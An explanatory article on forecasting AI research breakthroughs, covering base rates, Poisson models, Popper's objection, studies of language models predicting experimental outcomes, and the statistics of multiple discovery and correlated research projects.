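# Forecasting AI research breakthroughs: single results, overall rates and a growing research workforce

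## What is being forecast, and the ideas needed

Forecasting AI research breakthroughs means estimating in advance which research results will arrive, how many will arrive, or how much better AI systems will become. A breakthrough is a research result above a stated threshold of importance, which a forecaster has to set before counting breakthroughs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a survey of AI experts, states the common view that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, while longer-term progress in many fields, including computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, has been strikingly regular. Whether AI breakthroughs follow the same pattern is an open question. People debating it can easily misunderstand each other, because they use "forecasting research" to refer to at least four different questions.

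An invented example helps to distinguish them. A thousand research projects, including one called project 417, start on 1 January and finish by 31 December. Each has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, independently of the others, and nothing known in January shows which projects will succeed.

### Four questions

**Will this result arrive by a given date?** In the example, the question is whether project 417 will succeed by 31 December. Real questions tend to be very specific. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting test for AI models built from 4,760 scientific advances. One item is whether researchers will show, by December 2025, that a class of compounds strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without adding to the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart.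 The compounds act on the mu opioid receptor, the protein through which morphine relieves pain. Asking when a result will arrive is equivalent to asking whether it will arrive by a given date, since a full answer to either is a probability for every possible date.

**Who will find it, and how?** Wu and colleagues separate this from the question of arrival. For the opioid result, they wrote a multiple-choice item with four plausible chemical strategies and another item that calls for a full research plan. A forecaster might be nearly sure that somebody will find a safer opioid but have no idea which strategy will work. Forecasters can also predict who will find a result. On Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts, the user isinlor (2020) posted the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* These are famous mathematical problems that each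 carry a million-dollar prize. In late 2025, the combined forecast of 230 people gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, which gives almost no information about when it will be solved.

Some questions combine all of this. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also concerns the Millennium problems, but it requires an AI system working on its own and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. If a mathematician and an AI system found a correct proof together, the forecasting question would stay open even though the problem had been solved. The median forecast, from 17 people, was December 2035. We can't tell from that date when the same forecasters expected a solution of any kind.

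**How many results of this kind will arrive?** The forecaster names a class of results and a period, and any result in the class counts. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, the class is a published list of unsolved mathematics problems, and the count covers those that AI had solved by 1 May 2026. The answer was one or fewer. A yes-or-no question can also cover a class of results. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which had a combined forecast of 58%, would be settled by a solution to any of the open problems. The probability of a particular result can differ greatly from the probability of at least one result in its class. In the example, project 417 has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the thousand projects succeeds is above 99.99%.

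**How fast will a continuous measure of AI performance rise?** This question involves no counting. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes by combining scores on many tests of AI models into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on it. Since September 2024 the best score at any time has risen by about 14 points a year. The trend line, which Epoch AI fitted to data from 1 September 2026, reaches 169.9 on 31 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3. (A 90% interval is a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten.)

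The number of breakthroughs doesn't determine how much such an index rises. Ten breakthroughs might barely move it, or one might change its slope. Before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score had been rising by only 6 points a year. A trend-breaking breakthrough is a result that moves a measure of progress well above its earlier trend. We can't forecast one in the example of the thousand projects without specifying how much each success adds to performance.

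### Probabilities, base rates and reference classes

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes several accounts of what such a number means. One standard account treats it as a degree of belief and ties it to betting. If a forecaster gives project 417 a 1% chance of success, then one dollar is a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the project succeeds, and the forecaster should be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

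Degrees of belief need some check against the world. Frank Ramsey, who developed this account in the 1920s, proposed that the best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome will generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Forecasters call this match calibration. Someone who gives 1% to each of the thousand projects, and then sees ten of them succeed, is well calibrated, even though each of those ten forecasts looks bad on its own. But this person has shown no skill at telling which projects will succeed, and it is in this sense that a single project is hard to forecast. Answering "no" for every project would be right 99% of the time but would miss every breakthrough.

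The 1% in the example is an assumption. In practice, a forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened per unit of time or effort. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished base-rate information from information about the particular case. For a new novel, the case information is what one knows about its author, style and plot, and the base-rate information is what one knows about the sales of novels in general. They argued that people rely too heavily on case information, even when it is scant and unreliable.

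A base rate comes from a set of past cases, called the reference class, and there is nearly always more than one candidate. For the new novel, it could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardback novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky describe the choice as a trade-off. The broadest class gives the best estimate of how outcomes vary, but its members may be too unlike the case at hand. The narrowest class resembles the case but may contain too few outcomes to cover what could happen. Project 417 would present the same difficulty if its team used an unusual method. Suppose 50 earlier projects had used the method and 3 had succeeded. The narrow class gives 6% and the broad one gives 1%, but the 3 successes could easily have been 1 or 5, so it is not clear which figure deserves more weight.

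Some questions have hardly any reference class. Kahneman and Tversky's example was the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia, which an expert has to forecast from the particulars of the case. Their partial remedy was to change the quantity being forecast. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but much easier to compare by the percentage by which they exceed their budgets. Similarly, a forecaster can ask how many results of a given importance will arrive, instead of when a particular one will. This makes a base rate available, but it no longer answers the original question.

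### From single projects to a total

If each project scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected score is 0.01. The expected number of successes among the thousand projects is therefore 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value, measures the spread around 10. For one project it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the total is 9.9. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 3.1, which is roughly how far the total typically falls from 10. The total has about a 98% chance of being from 4 to 17 and about a 57% chance of being from 8 to 12. The most likely total is 10, but its probability is only 13%.

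So a forecaster who can only give each project a 1% chance of success can still give a useful range for how many will succeed. Knowing the total, however, would not show which projects will succeed. If someone learned in January that exactly ten of the 1,000 projects would succeed, the right forecast for project 417 would still be 1%.

### Event rates and the Poisson process

A forecaster may have a count of past results, but nobody has a list of real research projects with the correct chance of success for each. The useful quantity is then the event rate, written μ (mu), which is the expected number of breakthroughs per year. In the example, μ is 10. A forecaster who uses a base rate, which is a record of the past, as the event rate for the forecast period is assuming that nothing relevant has changed.

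People often state event rates in ordinary words. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, judges that massive, trend-breaking breakthroughs in AI come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years", at least for the automation of software engineering. This puts μ nearer to 0.1 than to 0.5 per year.

To get from a rate to probabilities, a forecaster needs a model of how events arrive. The simplest is the Poisson process, in which events arrive one at a time, independently of each other, at a given rate. Under this model the probability of exactly k events in t years is

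P(k) = (μt)^k × e^(−μt) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The expected number of events is μt, and the standard deviation is the square root of μt. With μ = 10 and t = 1, the standard deviation is 3.2 and the probability of exactly ten events is 12.5%, almost the same as the figures for the thousand projects. This is a general fact about large numbers of unlikely attempts: only the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of each has much effect on the total. Ten thousand projects with a 0.1% chance each would give practically the same forecast. A forecaster can therefore work with μ and remain ignorant of the projects behind it.

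The model predicts roughly how many events will occur, but not when. If the successes in the example arrive as a Poisson process through the year, the average gap between them is about five weeks, but 17% of gaps are shorter than a week and 15% are longer than ten weeks. There is a 43% chance that a given month has no successes. Clusters and dry spells appear even though the rate never changes, and a long dry spell does not make the next success more likely to come soon.

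At low rates, the number of events in a given period can differ greatly from the average. With μ = 0.1, an event happens once a decade on average, but any particular decade has a 37% chance of no events, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

### Where real research departs from the example

This example assumes that the thousand projects are independent, that their successes are equally important, and that their number is fixed. Real research violates all three assumptions. News of success in one laboratory can start a project in another. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI began working on the open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September 2026 after hearing rumours that others had solved two of them. When projects are linked in this way, or when a few results matter far more than the rest, the total can vary much more than the arithmetic above implies. The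 number of projects also changes. If there are two thousand projects next year, a base rate of ten breakthroughs a year gives a forecast of 10, while a base rate of one breakthrough per hundred projects gives a forecast of 20.

Economists call the growing input research effort, and measure it in researchers, researcher-years or spending. Much of the discussion of output in AI concerns algorithmic progress, meaning better AI methods that give the same performance with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists algorithmic advances as one of three drivers of AI progress, with computing power and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure them: the fall in the computation needed to train a model of fixed capability, or the rise in capability for a fixed amount of training computation. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month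 after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Researchers can seldom observe algorithmic progress directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, they usually estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for growth in computing power, much as economists estimate productivity. The estimate depends on scale, because many past improvements in method have helped mainly in large training runs, and a laboratory without the computing power for such runs would gain less from the same idea.

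## Forecasting whether one research result will arrive

The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had shown by logic alone that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge. If he was right in the broadest sense, there would be little point in testing how well people or AI systems forecast research results.

### Popper's argument

Popper made this argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to have found laws of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* lists the steps: the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history; we can't predict that growth by rational or scientific methods; so we can't predict the course of history, and theories that try to do so are misconceived. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Popper supported briefly by saying that if knowledge really grows, then "we cannot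 anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that understanding would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

Popper accepted that this remark was not a proof. Later, in *The Open Universe* (1982), he published what he considered a proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

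Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that Popper's conclusion follows only from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but that doesn't establish that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains such questions. The article still predicts plenty of surprises based on past ones, which is a better reason than Popper's.

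A simpler reply, which matters more for a forecaster, is that people can predict a discovery without knowing how to make it. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) sees no inherent problem in predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery, but he thinks we can't predict its detailed content, because anyone who could do that could make the discovery immediately. For example, at any time after Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers, was published in 1670, a forecaster could ask when someone would prove it. The forecaster couldn't have written out the proof in advance without proving the theorem, which Andrew Wiles finished doing in 1994.

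So Popper's argument rules out forecasting the full content of a new result, but not estimating the probability that some solution to a stated problem will appear by a given date. It also doesn't apply to results that already exist but are still secret. A laboratory may have had a result for months before outsiders start to forecast it, in which case they are forecasting its publication.

A more serious limit is that many important results answer questions nobody has asked yet. Rescher points out that Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics, because he lacked the concepts. While studying chicken cholera, Louis Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weakened culture and found that they later survived a dose that would kill an ordinary chicken. Nobody could have posted a useful forecasting question about that beforehand. Forecasts of single results therefore cover only results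 that somebody can already describe, which Rescher thinks tend to be less important.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

The most detailed evidence on how well people can forecast AI research results that they can describe comes from a fairly easy version of the task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal and asked which had worked better. For example, the ideas might be two ways of jailbreaking a language model, which means getting it to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

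The researchers took the ideas and their results from papers at AI conferences. They paired ideas only if the same paper had compared them on at least three benchmarks, and counted the idea that did better on most of those benchmarks as the winner. This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when the training data for their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended. Their system searched for related papers from before that date and passed summaries to a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the outcomes of the 6,000 earlier pairs.

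For comparison with this system, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 pairs. Five experts judged each pair, on a topic they knew, taking about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. The system was right on 64.4%.

This gap is seven pairs, 29 against 22, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60%, or 27 pairs. That figure overstates the experts' ability, because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones by their scores on the same pairs. Still, 45 pairs are too few to show that the system beats every good researcher. The finding that experts as a group had little idea which method would win is better supported and more relevant here.

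On the full test set, the system scored 77%. Untuned GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not do much better. Wen and colleagues describe these results as random guessing, but their scoring rule was strict. They asked each model about every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as wrong if the answer changed. Random guessing on each question would score only 25%. A consistent rule unrelated to success, such as always choosing the longer description if length didn't matter, would score about 50%. An untuned score of 52% could therefore reflect a little skill.

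Fine-tuning added a lot, but it helped the older GPT-3.5 Turbo much less, raising its score from 45% to 54%. This smaller gain suggests that the training pairs did not contain some trivial clue that any model could learn. Wen and colleagues also tested for clues directly by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and the system remained accurate.

Published papers are still a favourable setting, because authors choose what to publish. The researchers therefore tested the system on 33 pairs from an earlier project in which experts had carried out new, unpublished ideas, which took an average of 103 hours each. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

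### Smaller and newer models

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) showed that the task doesn't need a large model. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards for NLP benchmarks, and asked which idea in each pair scored higher on a given benchmark. They then trained Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Before training, it got 20% to 25% of the test pairs right under the same two-order rule, no better than coin tosses. After training on the outcomes, it got 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without special training.

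The trained model did better when the two ideas' scores were further apart. It was right on 71% of pairs about one standard deviation apart, and on about 85% of pairs two or three standard deviations apart. This makes sense, since small differences on a benchmark depend partly on luck and tuning.

It is less clear how far the skill transfers. The training and test ideas came from the same years, so the 77.1% doesn't show how well the model predicts results from later years. No version of the model reached 50% on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, all drawn from papers published in 2024 or later. The best version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs.

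Newer general-purpose models are better at a related task. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026) compared models' predictions of how much an idea would change performance with the actual changes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, Claude Fable 5.1 for 78% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 76%. The size of the change was harder to predict. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for an average of 49% of the variation in the real changes, ranging from 94% for classifying toxic comments to 39% for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 81% on one task to 2% on another, so its average would be a poor guide to how far to trust it on a new task.

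*TasteVal* (October 2026) tested research taste, here meaning skill at choosing experiments. Opus 5.5 beat the human experts at about a thirtieth of the cost, on tasks designed to give quick feedback and be easy to check.

### Why a breakthrough is harder to forecast

In all these comparisons, somebody has already had the idea and described it well enough for others to test. A forecaster of a breakthrough usually can't see the winning idea, which may not exist yet, or may belong to a team that lacks the money or computing power to try it. The forecaster also has to judge whether the breakthrough will arrive by a deadline, while Wen and colleagues' forecasters never had to predict when anything would happen.

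The outcome also differs, because one of two ideas has to win even if both are mediocre, whereas a breakthrough has to pass a threshold that most research never reaches. A forecaster who knows nothing therefore starts with a 50% chance of picking the better of two ideas, but can't assume those odds for a breakthrough.

Low base rates make even a good judge of ideas much less useful. Suppose someone applies a screening tool to the thousand projects in the earlier example, of which about ten will succeed. The tool picks 77% of the projects that will succeed and 23% of those that will fail, which gives a list of about 8 successes and 228 failures. A project on the list would have a 3.3% chance of success, compared with 1% for a project chosen at random. The tool would be useful for deciding which projects to fund, but the right forecast for each project on the list would still be that it will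 probably fail.

### Asking whether real advances will arrive

Wu and colleagues built a test closer to the real problem, called CUSP, which covers 4,760 results that first became public between January 2024 and March 2026. About a quarter of the results concern AI, and most of the others come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. They asked six models whether an advance would occur by a certain date, which of four approaches would produce it, and when it would appear. They scored each model on advances that came after its training data ended.

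| Model | Will it occur? (chance: 50%) | Which approach? (chance: 25%) | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4.9 months late |

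All six models were near chance at forecasting whether an advance would occur. Wu and colleagues add that someone who always answered "no" would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the models.

The models did better than these numbers suggest. The researchers wrote 2,755 yes-or-no questions about advances as published, for which the right answer is "yes", and another 3,656 in which they altered the published claim so that the right answer became "no". Always answering "no" therefore scores 57%. That score reflects how the researchers built the test, not how often research fails to deliver. The models' scores in the table also include a correction for a general preference for "yes" or "no". On a scale that gives both answers equal weight, always answering "no" would score 50%.

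Another reason to doubt that the yes-or-no questions measure foresight alone is that GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. So part of its difficulty must have been telling a true, very specific claim from a slightly altered one.

The earlier question about compounds that safely strengthen opioid pain relief shows how this happens. GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "no", reasoning that such a new and narrow finding had a low base rate. That reasoning is usually sound, but Wu and colleagues had taken the question from a published paper, so in this test a narrow and detailed claim was no less likely to be true. GPT-5.4 then wrongly answered "yes" to an altered version in which the compounds did not strengthen pain relief.

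In a small comparison covering 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%, using the same background documents. The researchers asked people to skip any result they recognised, but the results were already public, so half-remembered knowledge may have helped. The comparison shows that the questions were answerable, but GPT-4o was one of the oldest models in the study, so we don't know how people would compare with current models.

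The scores for choosing an approach are much higher, up to 79%. They don't contradict Popper, even though the approach is part of a discovery's content, because the researchers already knew the right answer and had put it among the four options. Proposing an approach was harder for the models than choosing one. Even GPT-5.4 averaged 5 out of 10, and only 3.3 out of 10 for what Wu and colleagues interpret as agreement with the approach that worked.

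The late dates need a similar qualification, because CUSP contains only advances that had arrived by March 2026. Suppose ten problems each have an even chance of being solved by then, and a forecaster sensibly gives a later date for all of them. About five will be solved in time to enter the test, and the forecaster's dates for those five will look too late. The test leaves out the five that take longer. The models may well be too cautious about dates, but this design would make a reasonable forecaster look too cautious as well.

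None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026. The October tests of newer models show progress in predicting experiments, but they don't cover forecasts of whether a named advance will arrive by a given date. CUSP's evidence on such forecasts covers only models up to GPT-5.4.

### Signs that a result is near

Some single results are much easier to forecast than others, and experts can often tell which. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well experts and AI models could predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models between 14% and 26%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on the most predictable. A forecaster should therefore first judge how predictable the result is. Four signs justify a probability well above the base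 rate.

Sometimes a measured trend is already close to the threshold. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked models when the top score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. When the gap is this small, a forecaster should compare it with the recent pace of improvement and give less weight to how impressive the new score sounds.

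A trend with a stated margin of error directly gives the probability of passing a threshold. Epoch AI's forecast for the best score on its index at the end of 2026 had a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two ends, there is a 95% chance of a score above 166.2 and a 5% chance of one above 176.3.

Popper would have objected to treating the trend as a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted that trends exist and can be useful, but pointed out that they can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. This risk matters less for a threshold two months away than for one ten years away.

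A scheduled training run is a second sign. Popper explained that astronomers can predict eclipses because they know what will happen if certain conditions hold, and know that those conditions do hold. He thought this worked only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, which society is not. A planned training run comes closer to such a system than most research does. A laboratory that has trained a series of smaller models may have a good estimate of how a larger one will score if the run goes ahead, and it knows the planned date. The forecaster then has to allow for what could go wrong. If the run has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the model then has an 80% chance of reaching the required score, and the laboratory then has an 85% chance of publishing before the deadline, the probability of all three is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 61%.

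A partial result can also bring a discovery close if the remaining step is routine. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unseen planet should be. Someone then had to point a telescope there, and when Johann Galle did, he found Neptune. That step could still have failed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos noted that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have had many explanations, such as interference from the atmosphere. A partial result is worth much less when most of the difficulty remains. Showing that a famous conjecture follows from a second, equally hard one does not necessarily bring a proof closer.

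Finally, several teams may be close to the same result, and only one has to succeed. If four teams each have an independent 30% chance of success this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But teams working on the same problem often depend on the same untested assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assumption is false and all four fail, and that if it is true, each team has an independent 60% chance. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 49%. It therefore helps to look for anything that could stop all the teams before multiplying their chances of failure.

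### When there are no such signs

Without any of these signs, the forecast should stay close to the base rate. Suppose a forecaster finds a list of 50 open problems of similar difficulty, and researchers solved two of them in the past year. That gives each problem a 4% chance of being solved within one year and about 8% within two. The list has to predate the solutions, because a list compiled afterwards from successful papers, as in CUSP, would leave out the problems that remained unsolved.

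A forecaster who thinks this problem is special should be able to say why, and should remember how poorly the NLP experts did on methods in their own field. A promising description is weak evidence. In the screening-tool calculation, a favourable verdict from a fairly accurate judge raised the chance of success only from 1% to 3.3%.

### The effect of narrow wording

Rescher describes a general trade-off between how detailed a claim is and how sure we can be of it. We may be quite sure that a tree is between 20 and 30 feet tall, and surer still that it is between 15 and 35. Each requirement added to a forecasting question likewise lowers the probability that all of them will be met, and these reductions multiply.

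In an invented version of the Millennium problem questions, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that anyone will solve a certain problem by the deadline. If it is solved, there is a 50% chance that an AI system made an essential contribution. If one did, there is a 30% chance that it worked without human help. If all that happens, there is a 50% chance that the proof passes peer review before the deadline. The probability that all four happen is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 1.5%. Someone who reads only the headline, "Will AI solve this problem?", could easily answer 10%, the probability that the first two requirements are met.

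It helps to write down each requirement and give it a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. This often shows that the main uncertainty has little to do with research. In the example, the peer review requirement alone halves the forecast. The forecaster should also check who wrote the question and when. Details copied from a known result, as in CUSP, don't reduce the probability the way details written before the result is known do.

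Broad wording, by contrast, can make a forecaster look better than they are. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a research community's literature up to a certain date, asked for up to five ideas the community would pursue, and compared these with later papers. The older Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were also broader, which made them easier to match with a later paper. The researchers could not determine how much of the advantage came from this breadth.

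## Why a total can be steadier than its parts, and when it is not

In the thousand-project example, the total was easier to forecast than any single project, because projects that do better than expected partly cancel out those that do worse. How much they cancel out depends on the expected number of successes and on whether the projects are independent.

### The square-root rule

If the expected count in a Poisson process is m, the standard deviation is √m, so the typical error as a share of the forecast is 1/√m. With a hundred times as many projects, the variance is a hundred times as large, but the standard deviation is only ten times as large.

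| Expected count | Standard deviation | Share of expected count | Range that holds the count about nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 to 2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 32% | 5 to 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 84 to 116 |

With an expected count of 100 breakthroughs in a year, the actual number will be within 20 of the forecast about 96% of the time. When the expected count is only 1, a year with no breakthroughs is as likely as a year with exactly one, so the forecaster can't say whether there will be any.

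Halving the relative error requires quadrupling the expected count. A forecaster can raise the count by covering a longer period, but at one breakthrough a year, an expected count of 100 takes a century, and the rate is very unlikely to stay constant for that long. The forecaster can instead count a broader class of results, but this usually means including less important ones. The rule accounts only for chance variation, and assumes that the forecaster knows the rate and that the projects are independent.

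### Multiple discovery

Researchers sometimes make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work, which offers some evidence on whether research behaves like many independent attempts. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone only hours before Elisha Gray. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases in 1922, and another sociologist, Robert Merton, counted about 260 in 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) took these cases to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

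In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued that luck could produce much the same pattern. He compared Merton's cases with a Poisson distribution that has a mean of 1. If a thousand discoveries are within reach of the science of the day, each is made by one team on average, and the teams' successes are independent, then 368 discoveries are never made, 368 are made once, 184 twice, 61 three times and 19 four or more times, so 26% are made more than once. The double, triple and quadruple discoveries in Merton's tally were in roughly these proportions.

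If Price was right, the total number of discoveries is predictable even though individual discoveries are not. Each discovery has a 63% chance of being made, so a forecaster could say little about any one of them. But the expected number made is 632, with a standard deviation of about 15, or about 2% of that number.

Discoveries are also much less inevitable in Price's model than Merton's phrase suggests, since more than a third of them never happen. Merton himself noted that we know which scientists made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

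*Creativity in Science* (Simonton, 2004) contrasts the view that discovery is largely a matter of chance with the view that it is the inevitable product of its time, or zeitgeist. Simonton, a psychologist, had earlier run six computer simulations that all started from chance. Some let researchers hear about each other's successes and failures, and some let the probability of success vary. All six produced the same distribution of double, triple and larger multiples, but they gave different numbers for the discoveries that nobody would make. The historical pattern therefore can't confirm Price's 37%. That figure comes from the model, because nobody can list the discoveries that were within reach but that everyone missed.

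### Problems with the lists

Lists of examples show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often, so Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that covered whole populations of researchers or results. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, about 2.5% would be beaten by the time they were done. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein structure they work out in a shared database, often before publication, and 2.9% of the proteins there had been worked on by more than one independent team. The rate was far lower among US patents. From 1998 to 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, about 0.02% of the patents granted on applications from a similar period.

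These rates are hard to reconcile with Price's mean of 1. Under his model, 264 of the 632 discoveries that somebody makes, or 42%, would be multiples. A rate of 2.5% would require a mean of about 0.05, and researchers would then miss 95% of the discoveries within reach. The gap is large even though the comparison is rough. Publication usually stops other teams from finishing, so these studies don't count discoveries that a second team would have made a few years later.

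Part of the explanation is that important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. That is close to Price's 42%, but it applies to inventions that historians already consider important. A single mean for all discoveries is therefore unrealistic. The famous ones may have a mean near 1, and most of the others a mean near zero.

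The results also depend on what counts as the same discovery. When Potter included serious attempts that failed and earlier descriptions of mechanisms that could plausibly have worked, the number of multiples rose from 72 to 105. One of these descriptions was Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, which he probably never built and almost certainly couldn't have built with the materials available. Whether two discoveries were independent was also a matter of judgement. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both found ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had examined a sample of Goodyear's. A similar problem arises with scientific papers. Bikard searched for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together as one finding, and writes in INSEAD Knowledge that some pairs are more alike than others.

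The evidence from multiples shows that several teams often pursue the same important result and that luck affects which of them succeed. It is too weak to supply a rate for a forecast, and it doesn't establish that the teams' successes are independent, as the square-root rule requires.

### Shared causes

In the blog post *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two’s?*, the computer scientist Lipton (2011) wondered why mathematicians so often prove a long-open theorem twice within a short time. His co-author Ken Regan tried a Poisson model. Five well-known problems took an average of about 25 years to solve after they were clearly stated. If proofs arrive at that rate, the chance of a second independent proof within a year of the first is about 1 in 25. Lipton thought the real proportion was higher among the big results in the fields he knew best.

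Several readers replied that the model was wrong to treat the proofs as independent. One of them, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, argued that a problem often goes from hopeless to reasonable because other results have provided new tools, which then become available to everyone. Another reader gave the example of a journal whose editors received four announcements of the same new way to tell knots apart within a few days in the autumn of 1984. The four groups had worked independently, but the recent work of the mathematician Vaughan Jones had inspired all of them.

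Inventions can have shared causes too. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* lists changes in market demand and new or cheaper materials among the reasons several teams arrive at an invention at about the same time. In AI research, a better open model could help thousands of projects at once, and a shortage of chips could delay them all.

Even a very weak correlation between projects can undo most of the benefit of pooling. Suppose the thousand projects each have a 1% chance of success, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.01. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and independent projects have a correlation of 0.) If one project succeeds, the chance that any other given project succeeds then rises from 1% to about 2%, a change that someone studying only two projects would probably never notice, even if they studied them closely.

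The variance of the total is the sum of the projects' own variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of projects. Each project's variance is 0.0099, as before, and the covariance of a pair is the correlation times this variance, or 0.01 × 0.0099 = 0.000099. There are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs, so

variance = 1,000 × 0.0099 + 999,000 × 0.000099 = 9.9 + 98.9 = 108.8

The standard deviation is the square root of 108.8, or about 10.4, compared with 3.1 for independent projects. The expected total is still 10. For n projects that each have a probability p of success and a correlation ρ (rho) with every other project, the general formula is

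variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The term in square brackets is the factor by which the links inflate the variance. Here it is about 11.

This correlation could arise if all the projects depended on a tool that works in only half of all years. Each project has a 2% chance of success in the years when the tool works, and they all fail in the other years. Each project's average chance of success is still 1%, but the total in any year is either zero or around 20. The chance of 8 to 12 successes falls from 57% for independent projects to about 2%. Other shared causes, such as funding that varies smoothly from year to year, would give less extreme patterns with the same standard deviation.

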